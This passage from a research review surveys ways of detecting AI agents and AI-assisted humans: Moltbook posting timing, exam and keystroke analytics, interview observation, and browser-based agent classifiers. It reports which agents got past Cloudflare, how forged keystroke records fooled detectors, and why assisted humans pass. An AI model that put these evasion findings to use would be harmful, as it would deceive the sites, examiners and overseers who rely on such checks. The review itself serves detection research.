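Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million Moltbook posts and 6.7 million comments up to March 9, 2026, and examined the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end. They called an agent irregular if the coefficient of variation of the intervals between its actions was 0.7 or more, and 99 of the 100 were. Yet these agents were plainly automated, because their median intervals were below four minutes and often below one. The most active agent carried out 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds.

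Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts and chose the busiest accounts, so their result does not directly contradict Li's percentages. But it shows that an account can have a high coefficient even when its posting is fully automated. The coefficient doesn't measure how long the intervals are, which is much more informative in these cases. Gaps of 0.01, 0.01 and 5 seconds have the same coefficient as gaps of 0.01, 0.01 and 5 hours, but nobody could write comments 0.01 seconds apart by hand.

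Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested whether the agents acted at random times. They pooled all 545,833 intervals between actions and compared them with the exponential distribution that random timing at a constant average rate would produce. The observed and predicted shares of intervals below a given length differed by as much as 42 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. About 26% of the intervals were shorter than a second, with long idle periods between the bursts. The researchers took this pattern as a sign that programs were processing actions in batches. Pooling weakens the test, because agents that each acted at random but at very different average rates would also fail it. Even without the test, the many intervals under a second are strong evidence of automation.

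In *Autoreflection* (2026), the philosopher Holly Lewis replies directly to Li. Lewis agrees that a regular heartbeat is a useful sign of automation across a population, since no person is likely to post exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week. But an agent might also act off schedule because another user mentions it, an outside program triggers it, the site limits its requests and it has to retry, its owner's laptop shuts down, or the owner runs out of paid usage. Lewis therefore treats irregular timing only as evidence about who is in control, though regular timing can settle the question.

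Lewis looks for posting faster than a person could manage. One prominent agent, eudaemon_0, wrote 310 posts and 6,224 comments over eleven calendar days. Almost half of the intervals between its comments were shorter than five seconds. Two comments, of 704 and 763 characters, appeared less than a thousandth of a second apart. Lewis argues that no person controlling the agent could plausibly sustain this pace.

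The argument is convincing about the execution channel, since software must have sent those comments, but weaker about the decision source. A person could have told the agent which discussions to join and what position to take, and the software would still have sent the comments a millisecond apart. The same limit applies to Lewis's remark about regularity. Posts that appear exactly on the hour for a week can establish that a program is publishing them, but a person may have written every one.

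Timing can also link accounts to one another, and Li's evidence for this does not depend on the heartbeat. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about 32% of all comments in the first ten days. At least two of the four commented on 877 of the same posts, where the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds and three quarters of the gaps were under a minute. Nearly all of the comments with usable timestamps appeared on a single day, February 5. Li infers that one operator was running a script that went through the posts in order, commenting from each account in turn. Busy agents watching the same feed might also comment close together, so a comparison with other pairs of very active accounts would strengthen the case. Like the matching statistics of poker bots, this evidence suggests common control but does not show how much of the content a person chose.

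### Commands and pauses

When a person directs an AI agent one command at a time, a log of the agent's actions should show short bursts separated by longer pauses. The agent responds to each instruction with a series of actions within seconds, then waits while the person reads the result and decides what to ask for next.

Suppose an agent carries out five commands in this way. Each command leads to ten actions two seconds apart, and the person waits two minutes before giving the next command. The log contains 45 intervals of 2 seconds and four of 120 seconds. Their mean is 11.6 seconds and their standard deviation is 32.6, so the coefficient of variation is 2.8.

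An autonomous agent could produce the same log, for example by carrying out ten actions, waiting two minutes for a program to finish, and continuing with the result. Zerhoudi and colleagues found bursts and idle periods of this general shape on Moltbook, and they attribute the pattern to batch processing rather than to people giving commands.

The pauses may still contain some evidence of who is in control. A person needs longer to read a long result than a short one, takes irregular breaks and sleeps. An agent's pauses depend on how long its tools take or when its timer runs out, so they may be the same length at three in the morning as at noon. These differences would be easiest to see over several days. An agent's pauses could still easily be mistaken for a person's, since it may wait for a website that is slower during working hours, or stop overnight because its owner has closed the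 laptop.

Even when a person causes a pause, they may not have chosen the agent's next action. Some agents stop to ask for approval before each risky step, and a user who clicks "allow" after 30 seconds leaves the same gap as one who spends 30 seconds typing a new instruction. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs a record of what the person entered during the pause as well as when the agent resumed.

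## Signs of AI help in exams, interviews and other human tasks

When a student types out a chatbot's answer, or a job candidate reads one aloud, a person carries out every action, so a check for automated input finds nothing. The help can still change how the person works. People working alone usually spend longer on hard questions, revise as they go and try options that turn out badly, and they can explain their answers afterwards. People who relay an AI's answers may do none of this.

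As with move times in chess, spending about as long on easy questions as on hard ones can be a sign that a student is relaying an AI's answers. This is suspicious only if the answers are good, because a student who guesses every answer also spends about the same time on each question.

### Leaving the exam page

In *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics*, Akçapınar (2025) looked for more direct signs that students had consulted an AI. Fifty-two first-year students took the final exam of a programming course in a supervised computer laboratory. They had 90 seconds for each of 25 multiple-choice questions, which appeared in random order, and could not return to earlier questions. The exam software counted how often each student selected text, right-clicked or left the exam page. Akçapınar chose these actions after examining browser extensions such as AnswerAI,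 with which a student typically selects the question, right-clicks and reads the answer in a pop-up.

An algorithm called k-means then sorted the students into six groups by how often they did these three things. The table combines the three groups that did all of them.

| Behaviour during the exam | Students | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three actions | 34 | 41 |
| All three, at varying levels | 11 | 57 to 83, depending on the group |
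| Mainly leaving the page | 6 | 72 |
| Only selecting text | 1 | 32 |

Akçapınar considered the 17 students in the second and third rows suspicious. Their high scores support that suspicion, since the algorithm did not use scores. But this was a real exam, and nobody established which students had used AI or which tools. A student who left the page might have been reading notes or searching the web. Without confirmed cases, the study could not measure a false-positive rate or a detection rate.

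Akçapınar (2026), in *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics*, analysed the same exam question by question, counting a question as suspicious if the student copied text, right-clicked or left the page while it was on the screen. Selecting text no longer counted, because some students do it while reading. The study labelled the 23 students with at least five suspicious questions "high-risk". The change in the rule had therefore moved at least six students from unsuspicious to suspicious.

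The later study did include a classifier, but it used students' coursework from the first eight weeks of the semester to predict who would be high-risk in the exam. Its most consistent inputs were how many course pages a student viewed, how many assignments they submitted and on how many days they watched course videos. Akçapınar trained the model on 51 students and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for all 52. It was right for 73.1% of them, whereas calling everyone low-risk would have been right for 55.8%. It caught 14 of the 23 high-risk students and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 29. With a lower threshold, it caught 21 but wrongly flagged 14.

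Even these errors are measured against suspicious behaviour, not proven cheating. The share of high-risk students in the class was also unusually high, at 44%. If it were 10% and the error rates stayed the same, only 28% of flagged students would be high-risk. Missing an assignment in week five is also not evidence of what a student did in the final exam. Akçapınar recommends using the predictions to offer students support, never to discipline them.

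The exam-page signs also depend on the student using the exam computer to get help. A student who photographs the questions with a phone does not have to select text, right-click or leave the page.

### The path of a search

The order in which a person explores options may reveal help from any device. *How to Detect (Unauthorized) AI Assistance in Tactical Decision-Making* (Gurney and King, 2025) presents this as a way to catch military personnel using AI without permission, but the experiment behind the article involved no military decisions. *Detecting AI Assistance in Abstract Complex Tasks* (King, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 398 online workers who turned two on-screen dials to find the highest point of an invisible landscape. Each dial had 24 settings, and after each try they learned the height at that point.

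Each participant searched four landscapes, two with a single peak and two with four peaks. They searched one of each kind alone and the other with an AI helper. The helper was a version of simulated annealing, not a chatbot. Simulated annealing is a search algorithm that sometimes accepts a worse position early on to avoid getting stuck on a minor peak.

King and colleagues turned each search into an image of 24 × 24 pixels, with one pixel for each combination of dial settings. In the simplest version, each pixel recorded the height the participant found at that combination, or was blank if they hadn't tried it. A richer version added layers that separated "exploitation", a try within two steps of an earlier one, from "exploration", a try at least three steps away. After a first try at (5, 5), for example, (6, 6) counts as exploitation because it is two steps away, while (5, 12) counts as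 exploration because it is seven steps away. One neural network classified the images, and a second processed the sequence of exploration and exploitation.

The best combination correctly classified 86.6% of the searches held back from training, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the evidence came from which points people tried and how high they were. Before the researchers fine-tuned the networks, the simplest images alone gave 82.3% accuracy, and adding the extra layers and the sequence raised this only to 83.6%. Help was generally easier to detect on landscapes with four peaks, perhaps because anyone can climb a single peak by going steadily upwards.

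Accuracy would probably be lower elsewhere, for several reasons. King and colleagues tuned the networks on the same data they tested them on, which may have raised the result slightly. They split the searches at random and report no separate test on new people, other tasks or a different helper. They also write that the search data contain the helper algorithm's behaviour, so the network may have recognized the algorithm's own choices. A person who listens to advice and then decides might leave a much weaker pattern.

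It is also unclear what the network detected. Gurney and King describe assisted searches as structured and repeatable, but according to the paper, exploration appeared more erratic with the helper. An accused person would have difficulty contesting a classification that nobody can explain, and the network's classifications were only 86.6% accurate.

### Composing and transcribing

Written answers offer more detailed evidence because a keystroke log records when the writer pressed and released each key. People composing a text plan what to say, put it into words and go back to change it, while people transcribing one read a few words, type them and look back at the source.

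In *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024) compared 500 essays composed by online workers with 500 copies that other workers typed from them.

| Average per essay | Composing | Transcribing |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a pause (over 0.2 seconds) | 1.65 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Pause before a sentence | 12.7 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| Number of pauses within words | 409 | 765 |
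| Typical burst of typing before a revision | 6.3 seconds | 12.2 seconds |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Characters inserted into earlier text | 308 | 11 |

A model trained on 65 such measures made only three errors on 300 essays it had not seen. At least one of the misclassified essays came from a writer in the composing group who had made almost no insertions. Crossley and colleagues could not tell whether this writer had used an AI or had planned carefully and needed few changes. If the reason was careful planning, honest writers who rarely revise can be misclassified as copyists.

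The copyists typed from other workers' essays, so the test measured copying in general, not the use of AI. One advantage is that the method does not depend on how a particular chatbot writes. But it could also flag a student who used no AI and was only typing up an essay drafted on paper.

*Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) also compares the length of pauses with the difficulty of the words that follow them, using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 when ranking the words by pause length gives the same order as ranking them by difficulty, and about 0 when there is no relationship. Difficulty can mean how hard a word is to predict from the words before it. The table gives an invented example with five words.

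| Difficulty rank of the word | Pause when composing | Pause when copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 0.3 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 2 | 0.2 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 3 | 0.6 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 5 (hardest) | 1.5 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

To calculate the correlation, we rank the pauses from shortest to longest and take the difference *d* between each word's two ranks. For *n* words without ties, the correlation is

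ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The squared differences add up to 4 for composing and 18 for copying, so the correlations are 1 − 24/120 = 0.8 and 1 − 108/120 = 0.1.

For real texts, Condrey gives typical correlations of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and less than 0.15 for copying. These ranges come largely from different datasets, with different people typing different texts. Condrey, who works for the company Writerslogic, also reports an AUC of 0.83 for a classifier that combines seven timing measures. Condrey warns that the method may give wrong results for several groups. People writing in a second language may pause before difficult words even when copying, and motor impairments, unpractised typing and screen readers can change the timing for reasons unrelated to authorship.

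Roh, Kumar and Ngo (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes*, tested people who really were using AI text. In separate sessions, 69 Korean university students answered six questions unaided, paraphrased ChatGPT's answers to six questions, and retyped its answers word for word. The researchers trained models on data from some students and tested them on data from others.

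The best model was about 93% accurate. It correctly classified all of the retyped work, 95% of the unaided work and 83% of the paraphrased work. The false-positive rate was therefore about 5%, even though the model pooled all six answers from each session, a total of at least 600 words. Paraphrasing is harder to recognize because the student writes the sentences, even though the AI supplied the ideas.

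Eighteen fluent Korean speakers who saw only the finished texts did much worse. They correctly identified 69% of the unaided answers, wrongly suspecting AI help in the rest, and identified 49% of the retyped answers and 42% of the paraphrased ones. Guessing would give 33%.

### New people and new tasks

These models work better on new people than on new tasks. *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) combines four datasets. In two, 124 people first answered questions unaided and later typed ChatGPT's answers, either word for word or paraphrased. In the other two, 353 people wrote freely and retyped human texts. The study reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged answers that were assisted with the share of assisted answers that the detector flags.

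| Study | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Roh and colleagues | New people, same range of questions | About 93% accuracy |
| Roh and colleagues | New people, easier or harder questions, using key timings | Below 72% accuracy |
| Roh and colleagues | The same, using pauses, bursts and deletions | 81–87% accuracy |
| Mehta and colleagues | New people, all four datasets mixed | F1 of 97% |
| Mehta and colleagues | New topic within one dataset | F1 of 80–82% |
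| Mehta and colleagues | Trained on retyped human texts, tested on AI-assisted answers | F1 of 72% |

If half of the answers are assisted, a detector that flags every answer gets an F1 of 67%, so 72% is a weak result. The detector's two error rates in this test were 94.9% and 1.0%, which means it was putting nearly everything in the same class. A university that bought a detector trained on other people's copying exercises could get similar results without knowing it, so it would need to test the detector on its own students and assignments first.

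Mehta and colleagues also tried to fool their detectors with forged keystroke records built from a student's earlier typing. Two of the three detectors missed more than 93% of the forgeries. After the researchers added forgeries to the training data, the detectors caught them all, but the test forgeries came from the same program as the training ones. In an exam, a student would need software to send the fake keystrokes, which a detector of automated input might catch. A student typing AI-assisted answers by hand could only try to imitate natural pauses and revisions.

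None of these tests covers selective assistance, in which a student asks an AI for one argument or copies one sentence. Mehta and colleagues' feature-based detectors examine 1,000 keystrokes at a time, perhaps 200 words, so one copied sentence would be only a small part of what they measure. As in chess, occasional help is probably much harder to detect than continuous help.

### Suspicion in live interviews

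Interviewers usually have no keystroke log, so they rely on what they see and hear. Programs such as Cluely listen to a video call and display suggested answers within seconds. Spero's *Spotting an AI Cheater in Research* describes a small blind test at Red Hat, a software company whose researchers interview people about its products. Four colleagues each gave two short interviews about subjects such as hobbies and films. In some interviews they spoke from their own knowledge, and in others they could use Cluely. The moderator did not know which were which. Eleven observers watched the recordings and judged whether each speaker had used AI.

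The observers were right in 64 of 82 judgements (78%). They recognized AI help about three times in four and wrongly suspected unaided speakers about one time in five. When they wrongly suspected someone, their average confidence was 4.5 out of 5. Spero concludes that observers were most confident when they were wrong, but the article gives no confidence figure for correct judgements.

Before the test, some Red Hat researchers had been flagging up to 20% of the participants in their studies as fraudulent. If their false-positive rate was one in five, like the observers', they would have flagged that many even if nobody had cheated.

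The pilot is too small to establish the rate precisely. The 82 judgements concerned only eight interviews, so one unusual speaker could have caused several of the errors. The observers also knew that some speakers were using AI. The topics were either very familiar or completely unfamiliar to the speakers, so the observers may have been reacting partly to ignorance of the subject. A candidate who knows the field and needs help with only one question could be harder to catch.

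Spero found that observers who correctly identified AI use often mentioned a gaze that kept returning to the same spot, a stock phrase before every answer, encyclopedic detail or the sound of typing after a question. Unaided speakers more often rambled, contradicted themselves or forgot things. Response speed was misleading, since real experts also pause to think and AI users can answer quickly.

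### Follow-up questions and supervision

Interviewers and examiners can also actively test people for AI help. A teacher might ask a student who submitted a sorting program to explain one line and then change the program to sort in reverse. A student who wrote the program should find this fairly easy, while one who copied it may not know where to start.

The result is better evidence of whether the student understands the work than of who wrote it. A student who used AI and then studied the answer could pass, and an honest student could freeze and fail. This matters for an accusation of cheating, but it may not matter much to a teacher who mainly wants to know what the student has learned.

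Spero recommends asking interviewees for personal stories, especially about failures, frustrations and tools they gave up on, because AI answers tend to be balanced and diplomatic. The pilot did not test this advice. A program that listens to the call also picks up follow-up questions, and a chatbot can easily invent a story about a failed project. Before the pilot, Spero's manager used Cluely to answer questions about rock climbing, which she knew nothing about. Follow-up questions are therefore most useful when the person cannot consult an AI while answering.

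Supervision does not always provide those conditions. The students in Akçapınar's exam were in a laboratory with their instructor and had been told not to leave the exam page, but many left it anyway. Locking the browser would have prevented that, but not help from a separate device.

Times Higher Education's *‘No defence’ against wearable AI in exams, researchers warn* (2026) reports an argument by Thomas Corbin and colleagues at Deakin University in Australia that universities cannot enforce a ban on wearable AI, and that a ban would give them false confidence that their exams were free of AI. AI-enabled glasses, earbuds, rings and hearing aids can look like ordinary ones, and wearers can control some of them with silent gestures. Enforcing a ban would also mean treating a student's hearing aids or headscarf as suspicious. Corbin suggests that the solution might be to stop holding exams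 and design assessments that do not require separating students from technology.

The warning is based on what the devices can do, not on a measured rate of undetected cheating. It is most serious for oral exams and multiple-choice tests, where a hidden device could supply the whole answer. A student typing an essay from text shown in smart glasses would still be transcribing, so the keystroke log should still show the short pauses and few revisions.

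## How AI agents are detected on websites, and why assisted humans pass

Keystroke logs can help distinguish copying from composing, but websites that look for AI agents usually check for signs that software is operating the browser. Assisted humans pass this check because they use the mouse and keyboard themselves.

### From browser event to verdict

When someone uses a web page, the browser generates events. Moving the pointer produces "mousemove" events, pressing the mouse button produces a "mousedown", and releasing it produces a "mouseup". Typing and scrolling also produce events. A script on the page can record the time and position of each event and send them to the site's server.

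The server also has information from the connection itself. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran a test site that logged each visitor's IP address, request headers, and the settings the browser offered when it opened an encrypted connection. They also designed pages where agents might behave differently from people. On one, a button appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel, so a visitor who clicked it without hovering had probably found it in the page's code.

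The next step is to turn the record into features, which are numbers that summarize it. The table gives an invented example in which a person and an agent each make three clicks.

| Feature | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer events before the first click | 40 | 1 |
| Time the button was down | 95, 130 and 105 ms | 1, 1 and 2 ms |
| Average time down | 110 ms | 1.3 ms |
| Standard deviation | 18 ms | 0.6 ms |

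A classifier then learns from labelled sessions which features go with which kind of visitor. A simple one, the decision tree, works through yes-or-no questions, such as whether the average time down is below 20 milliseconds. XGBoost, a method that several researchers have used for this purpose, combines many small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The trees' outputs add up to a score *s* for each class, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities:

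*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ).

If a session scores 2 for "human", 1 for "agent" and 0 for "conventional bot", the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the verdict is "human". The probabilities must add up to 1, so the classifier assigns every visitor to one of the three classes, even a visitor who fits none of them.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a site can learn about its visitors without recording their behaviour. The researchers sent six agents to test sites with common defences, including CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools. Two got past every defence in at least one configuration. But the researchers could distinguish all six from people, and from one another, by combining details of the network connection, headers and browser. Features meant to hide an agent often made it easier to detect. The human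 data came only from visits the researchers made on their own two computers, so the study does not show how often this method would flag ordinary visitors with unusual settings.

Network details are least useful for detecting an agent that runs on its user's computer, because it shares the user's IP address. Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, also had the same three encrypted-connection fingerprints as a person using the same version of Chrome. An assisted human can match an unaided one even more closely, because both can use the same computer, connection and browser.

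### Seven agents and 56 students

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared how AI agents and people booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum on a website built for the study. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent completed 1,000 trials, split across the three tasks, and 56 undergraduates contributed 546 sessions on their own computers. Each visitor had a separate version of the site, so the researchers knew which visitor had produced each record.

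From these records they calculated 418 browser features, such as screen size and installed fonts, and 50 features of typing, scrolling and pointer movement. If a session lacked the events needed to calculate a behavioural feature, they set that feature to −1 so the classifier could also learn from the absence of those events. They trained XGBoost on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. The table gives its F1 scores for identifying humans and each of the seven agents, where 1 means no errors.

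| Features | Tasks included in training | Task left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser only | 0.82 | not tested |
| Behaviour only | 0.9994 | 0.63–0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93–0.97 |

The clearest difference was in pointer movement. All seven agents jumped straight to the place they clicked, whereas the students produced a continuous stream of movements.

Typing also differed. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text, and Claude normally filled in fields without pressing any keys. Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern pressed keys, but on average only 1 to 10 milliseconds apart. ChatGPT Agent pasted with the Windows shortcut Ctrl+V even when its browser reported running on a Mac. Skyvern inserted most of a long text at once and typed only the last 20 characters.

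With both sets of features, the classifier's performance in recognizing these patterns levelled off after about one minute of a session.

The lower scores on unfamiliar tasks suggest that such a classifier may be less accurate when a site uses it on its own pages. But they do not show how many people it would mistake for agents, because the F1 score also falls when the classifier confuses one agent with another.

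The perfect score doesn't rule out false positives either. The test set contained about 109 human sessions, and a detector with a 2.7% false-positive rate would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. On a site where 1% of visitors are agents, that detector would flag nearly three people for every agent. The students also came from a single university, and other visitors may use autofill, which enters text without key presses.

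Wang and colleagues then turned on Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots and had the agents repeat the tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed the tasks. Manus is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably caught it because it identified itself. Agents can also sign their requests to prove their identity, but this is voluntary. The comparison with Cloudflare favours the researchers' classifier, because they had trained it on these same agents and pages. It also does not cover Cloudflare's paid products.

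Kang and colleagues found a similar result with newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol. Their decision tree distinguished six agents, human visitors and conventional web crawlers with 100% accuracy, although each agent completed only 30 runs. The individual traces differed between the two studies. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the Claude and ChatGPT agents entered text one key at a time. The traces therefore depend on the product and how it operates the browser, and a detector will need new examples as products change.

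### Detectors with no class for agents

Many bot detectors sort visitors into only two classes, human and bot. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) studied how such detectors classify AI agents. They trained four models on sessions from humans and simulated conventional bots, then tested the models on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a widely used browser automation tool.

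| Two-class model | Agents classed as human |
|---|---|
| MLP, a simple neural network | 39.1% |
| SAINT, a neural network for tabular data | 34.5% |
| Random forest, a large set of decision trees | 30.0% |
| XGBoost | 0% |

When the researchers then added a third class for agents and included agent sessions in the training data, the errors disappeared. They tested three kinds of model on ten random samples each, and in all 30 runs the models identified every agent and never mistook a human or a conventional bot for one.

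Choudhary and colleagues conclude that two-class detectors miss agents because they have no class for them, but their experiment added a new label and new training examples at the same time. It is safer to conclude that a detector needs examples of each kind of visitor it is meant to recognize. As the researchers acknowledge, a two-class detector would also catch agents if its training data included them as bots. XGBoost caught every agent with only two classes, which they describe as coincidental because the model relied on missing scroll and pointer events. A separate label matters mainly to sites that want to treat agents differently from other bots.

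The human and agent data also came from different tasks. The people solved CAPTCHAs with a mouse, while Claude did ten web tasks, such as filling in forms, logging in and reading Wikipedia. A classifier could therefore score well by recognizing the task instead of the visitor. To check for this, the researchers removed features such as typing speed and scrolling, and the classifiers still identified every agent.

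This weakens the objection but does not eliminate it. The remaining features included the rate of pointer events, which may be higher when people solve a visual puzzle than when they read an article. Wang and colleagues' comparison is more convincing here because their students and agents did the same tasks.

### A signal from automation, not reasoning

Choudhary and colleagues had expected an agent to pause while its language model processed the page, then carry out a burst of actions. They designed four features to capture this timing pattern, including how much the time between actions varied.

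They then removed features one by one, starting with the least important. The detector still caught every agent after they had removed all four timing features. Two other features, the rate of pointer events and the variation in how long each click lasted, were enough to identify every agent with no false alarms.

Both features reflect how the agent controls the browser, not how it reasons. Playwright does not generate the stream of small movements that a physical mouse produces, and its clicks vary very little in duration. The detector still identified all 524 further sessions in which the agent's pointer followed paths recorded from real people. Choudhary and colleagues therefore describe it as a detector of automation, and their results apply only to agents that control the browser in this way.

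Their search for the smallest useful set of features also shows why a detection rate can mislead. Using only one feature, based on how straight the pointer's path was, the classifier caught every agent because it labelled every session an agent. There were equal numbers of humans, bots and agents, so two thirds of those labels were wrong.

Near-perfect detection results against today's ordinary agents may not last. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, November 2026) reported that some purpose-built agents were hard to detect.

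A detector that relies on automation traces identifies whether software or a person is operating the browser. It should flag a directed agent that clicks only what its user tells it to, just as it flags an autonomous one. It should pass both assisted and unaided humans, because in both cases a person is operating the browser.

### Why assisted humans pass

Suppose one of the students in the flight-booking task asks a chatbot on her phone which flight to choose, then books it herself. She moves the pointer along a curve, holds the button down for about a tenth of a second and types at an uneven speed. The features that separated agents from students would place her with the students. More precise recording would not reveal the chatbot's help, because it would only confirm that a person was using the mouse.

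People have long evaded bot detection by using humans instead of bots. Gorwa and Guilbeault note that paid "clickworkers" can replace automated accounts and behave enough like ordinary users to avoid spam filters and bot detectors.

The classifier built by Wang and colleagues also has no class for someone in the student's position. It must label her either as human or as one of seven agents, and "human" is the closest fit. Adding a class for mixed control would help only if the recorded features differed between assisted and unaided people. If a pattern is equally common in both groups, observing it doesn't change the odds that a person had assistance, however many labelled examples the classifier has trained on.

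Some features probably do differ. A person typing out a chatbot's forum post is likely to pause for less time and revise less than someone composing their own, as the transcription experiments found. The classifier already measures the time between keystrokes, so it might learn to recognize this. The flight-booking task would offer much less evidence, because most of the typing is short entries that require no composing. The difference is even smaller if the person takes advice on only a few actions, just as occasional engine moves are hard to spot among a chess player's own.

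Control can change hands during a session, for example when an agent fills in a form and leaves the payment page to its user. A detector that summarizes the whole session has to classify both parts together. Wang and colleagues tested shorter periods, from 5 seconds to 3 minutes, but each began with the first action in the session. To find the point where a person took over, a detector would have to classify successive parts of the session separately.

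### Twitter bots with human writers

Accounts controlled partly by software and partly by people also caused problems for earlier detectors. *Social Bots* describes an experiment with 30 fake Twitter accounts, run with the German television station Pro7. Software controlled when each account was active, whom it followed and when it posted, giving each its own daily rhythm with some random variation. People wrote the content. The accounts gained about 1,350 followers within eight days.

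The researchers then used BotOrNot to check the 27 accounts that had remained continuously active. This detector combined more than 1,150 features into an estimated probability that an account was automated. Its estimates ranged from 37% to 60% and averaged 48%. A cut-off of 50% would have caught 11 of the 27, and a cut-off of 70% would have caught none.

As a group, the bots scored significantly higher on BotOrNot than a sample of ordinary accounts, but the score for any one account was not enough to identify it as a bot. Their timing and networks of friends resembled those of ordinary German users, but their profiles were suspiciously new and their language was unusual, perhaps because of the slang in their posts. The researchers could see these signs because they already knew which accounts belonged to the group.

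This supports the idea that mixed control can defeat a detector, but it is only indirect evidence about assisted humans because the roles were reversed: people supplied the content and software carried out the actions. The researchers also programmed the software to imitate human habits and had no comparison group with machine-written posts, so it is unclear how much the human writing helped. Gorwa and Guilbeault's review of research from the period draws a stronger conclusion, that any human involvement was enough to mislead detectors based on account features.

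### Testing assisted humans directly

No recent study appears to have tested an agent detector on people carrying out an AI's advice. Researchers could run such a test on a site like the one used for the flight-booking task. The tasks would have to be hard enough for advice to matter, such as finding the best flight under several constraints. The same people would complete different versions of each task under the first four conditions in the table, in random order.

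| Condition | Who chooses | Who clicks and types | Likely verdict from current detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Participant | Participant | Human |
| Written instructions | Another person | Participant | Human |
| Full AI advice | AI | Participant | Human |
| Occasional AI advice | Participant, with AI help on one choice in ten | Participant | Human |
| Directed agent | Participant | Software | Agent |
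| Autonomous agent | AI | Software | Agent |

Participants would receive the advice on a separate device, and the researchers would record each recommendation and whether the participant followed it. The written instructions are a control because someone following another person's notes may pause and click much like someone following an AI. A detector that flagged both would not be specific to AI.

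The researchers would first run existing detectors unchanged. If these respond only to automation, they should class assisted and unaided sessions as human equally often. The researchers would then train a new classifier with a class for assisted humans and test it on people and tasks absent from the training data. An AUC near 0.5 would suggest that the features contain no usable sign of advice. A higher AUC would justify examining which features were responsible.

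The test would need many unaided participants to measure false positives. If the classifier flagged none of 300 unaided people, the researchers could be 95% confident that its false-positive rate among similar people was below about 1%.

### Measuring how a task is solved

An AI's choices might leave a recognizable pattern even when a person makes the clicks. *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Process Turing Test", which examines both how someone solves a task and how good the result is. Three of the paper's four authors work at the company Proof of Human.

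The researchers used 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology. They analysed results from 97 people and from 150 runs by agents based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 13 of the tasks, the agents and the people did not differ significantly in performance. On these, a classifier that used only performance had an average AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. A classifier that used measures of how each participant solved the task averaged 0.88.

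In one of the tasks, the Iowa Gambling Task, players choose repeatedly from four decks of cards with different risks and rewards. The process measures include how often a player stays with a deck after a win and switches after a loss. The table shows two invented players with the same results.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result for both players | win | win | loss | win | loss | win |
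| First player's deck | C | C | C | D | D | A |
| Second player's deck | C | D | C | C | A | A |

Both players win four times and lose twice. The first player stays after every win and switches after every loss, while the second does the opposite. If a person asked an AI which deck to pick each time and always followed its answer, these measures would describe the AI's strategy, though some other measures in the test would not.

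| Process measure | Would it reflect the AI if a person copied its answers by hand? |
|---|---|
| Staying with a deck after a win | Yes |
| Recalling digits in the wrong order | Yes, if the person entered the AI's answer unchanged |
| Order of clicks on CAPTCHA images | Only if the person followed the AI's order |
| Distance of a click from the centre of a target | No, because it depends on the person's hand |

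The Process Turing Test could therefore expose some decisions that an AI makes and a person carries out, but Rmus and colleagues did not test this. Software carried out all of the agents' actions, and some of the process measures depend on clicking. A useful first step would be to recalculate the AUC using only measures of the choices made. The researchers would then need to repeat the tasks with people following an AI's advice.

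Selective assistance would weaken this method too. Each task has at most ten rounds, so someone who took advice on two rounds would still make most of the choices the test measures.

The pattern also depends on which AI gives the advice. In a further experiment with three of the tasks, a classifier mistook no more than 20% of runs by GPT-5, Gemini or Claude for human, compared with 44% for Centaur, a model trained on more than ten million human choices. For models that the researchers had trained to match people's process measures on a particular task, the average was 66% on that task and 20% on a different one.

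A website could not rely on such a test as an entrance check, even if the test worked perfectly. Someone who planned to use AI advice later could pass a one-minute test unaided, just as a person can solve a CAPTCHA before starting a bot. To detect the advice, the site would have to measure the choices people make in the activity itself, such as a player's chess moves or a student's exam answers.

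## From a suspicious score to a finding of cheating

When a site scores players on their choices, someone has to decide whether a high score justifies an accusation. To decide, they need to know the chance that a player who scored that high was cheating. The tail probability of a z-score is instead the chance that an honest player would score that high.

### Why a rare result is not the probability of guilt

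Suppose one player in 1,000 cheats and a test catches half of the cheaters. An honest player has about a 1 in 740 chance of a z-score of at least 3, and about a 1 in 32,000 chance of at least 4. The table applies these figures to a million players.

| Flag at | Cheats flagged | Honest players flagged | Chance that a flagged player cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 3 | 500 | 1,349 | 27% |
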